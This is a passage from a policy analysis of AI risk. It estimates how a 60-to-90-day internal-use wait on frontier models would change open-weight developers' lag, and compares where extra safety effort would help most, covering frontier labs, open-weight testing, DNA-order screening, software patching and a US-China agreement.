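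Amodei's September essay suggested that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but on these estimates the wait would provide about four months. Some critics think Anthropic's own version, a 14-day promise, is hardly worth having. Häggström (2026) calls it "lame" in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Lifland is more positive, partly because companies would practise a technique they might later need for much longer.

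### Would open-weight developers catch up?

The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days happens to be about as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on the index that Raschka used, but that alone doesn't show that the wait would wipe out the American companies' lead.

But the wait is the time between a company finishing a model and using it for research, whereas the lag compares two developers. The company doesn't lose its new model during the wait, and it may even sell access to it. To work out the effect on the lag, we need to know how much later each side would reach a given level:

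new lag = old lag − delay to closed models + delay to open-weight models.

Open-weight developers might be delayed too, because they can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet. Nobody has measured how much of a delay would pass on to them, so the table shows several possibilities, starting from a lag of six months.

| Rule on the closed companies | Delay to closed models | Delay to open-weight models | New lag |
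|---|---|---|---|
| 60-day wait, no effect on followers | 4 months | 0 | 2 months |
| 60-day wait, half the delay passes on | 4 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 60-day wait, the whole delay passes on | 4 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| Two-year slowdown, half the delay passes on | 24 months | 12 months | open-weight models lead by 6 months |

So a 60-day wait alone probably wouldn't let open-weight developers overtake. The four months are the total delay by the time of superintelligence, and earlier abilities would be delayed less. But a slowdown long enough to satisfy the strongest critics might let competitors overtake. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary.

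Under the rule, if a company sold access to its new model during the wait, a foreign rival could use the model for AI research from the first day, while the company could not. Delaying the release by the same length of time would close that loophole. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, according to Parekh.

Amodei pairs his plan with tighter export controls on chips. In the earlier illustration, halving the followers' computing power added about four months to their lag, which would roughly offset a 60-day wait. But chip controls wouldn't slow Amazon or Meta, so an American law would have to cover any domestic open-weight developer that got close enough.

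A shorter lag is also less harmful than it sounds if it comes only from slowing the closed companies, because dangerous open-weight models would not arrive any sooner. People would still have less warning, and defenders would have less time to use better closed models before open-weight models catch up. A hospital network that needs 18 months to secure itself, and starts only when a closed model becomes dangerous, would be exposed for 16 months with a two-month lag, compared with 12 months with a six-month lag. If it started now, the slowdown would not reduce its preparation time.

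### Where the next unit of effort could go

Extra safety work could go into the frontier companies, open-weight releases, defences that work against any model, or international agreement.

| Use of effort | Harm it mainly reduces | Feasibility | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies | loss of control; misuse of closed models | high: few firms, and some already accept outside evaluators | the companies; American and European governments |
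| Open-weight releases | misuse after release | good for American developers; poor for Chinese ones without Beijing's help | developers; hosting sites and cloud companies; governments |
| Shared defences | misuse of any model | good for DNA-order screening and software repairs; slow for hospitals and vaccines | governments; DNA companies; software maintainers; hospitals |
| International agreement | loss of control and misuse | uncertain | mainly the American and Chinese governments |

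To reduce the risk of loss of control, the next researcher or inspector should usually go to a frontier company, where the most capable models run first. A rule on internal use would also cover the months before release, which a rule on open weights would not. However, Parekh reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment and security and was moving more than 100 others, so each additional person may add less than the first did.

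For hacking, software repairs look neglected by comparison. If each engineer could check and fix two flaws a week, about 45 engineers would clear Anthropic's backlog of 4,458 unpatched reports in a year. The rate is a guess, some reports will be mistaken, and new ones will keep arriving, but that team would be small compared with the staff of a leading AI company. Any government or large software firm could pay for it without waiting for a new law.

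In biology, extra effort could go into DNA-order screening, in which a company that makes DNA compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the buyer is. If nine sellers in ten do this, a careful attacker can still go to the tenth. Making screening compulsory for every seller would therefore help much more than improving the checks at companies that already screen. Other defences would still be necessary, since a skilled attacker might split an order among several sellers or make the DNA themselves.

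Safety work on open-weight models is most useful just before the weights are published. A government could require Amazon's and Meta's models to pass the same hacking and biology tests as OpenAI's, which would close the exemption in the White House framework with little added burden. Without Chinese participation, though, the next dangerous open-weight model could easily come from a company whose models never went through these tests.

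That makes an agreement with China unusually valuable, because one government could commit Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba to it. MacCarthy thinks the United States and China could cooperate on narrow technical risks, as they already do against child-abuse networks and online scams. He would strengthen America's negotiating position by making safety tests a condition of selling any AI model there, open or closed. Amodei says the White House has also taken steps towards an incident hotline with China.

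A narrow agreement might require developers to give notice and share test results before publishing the weights of models above a set level of ability. Breaches would be easy to detect because the release is public, whereas a secret training run might go unnoticed. But people would already have downloaded the model by then. The notice period would therefore matter more than the penalty, and it would have to be long enough for a government to run the tests and for the developer to change its mind.
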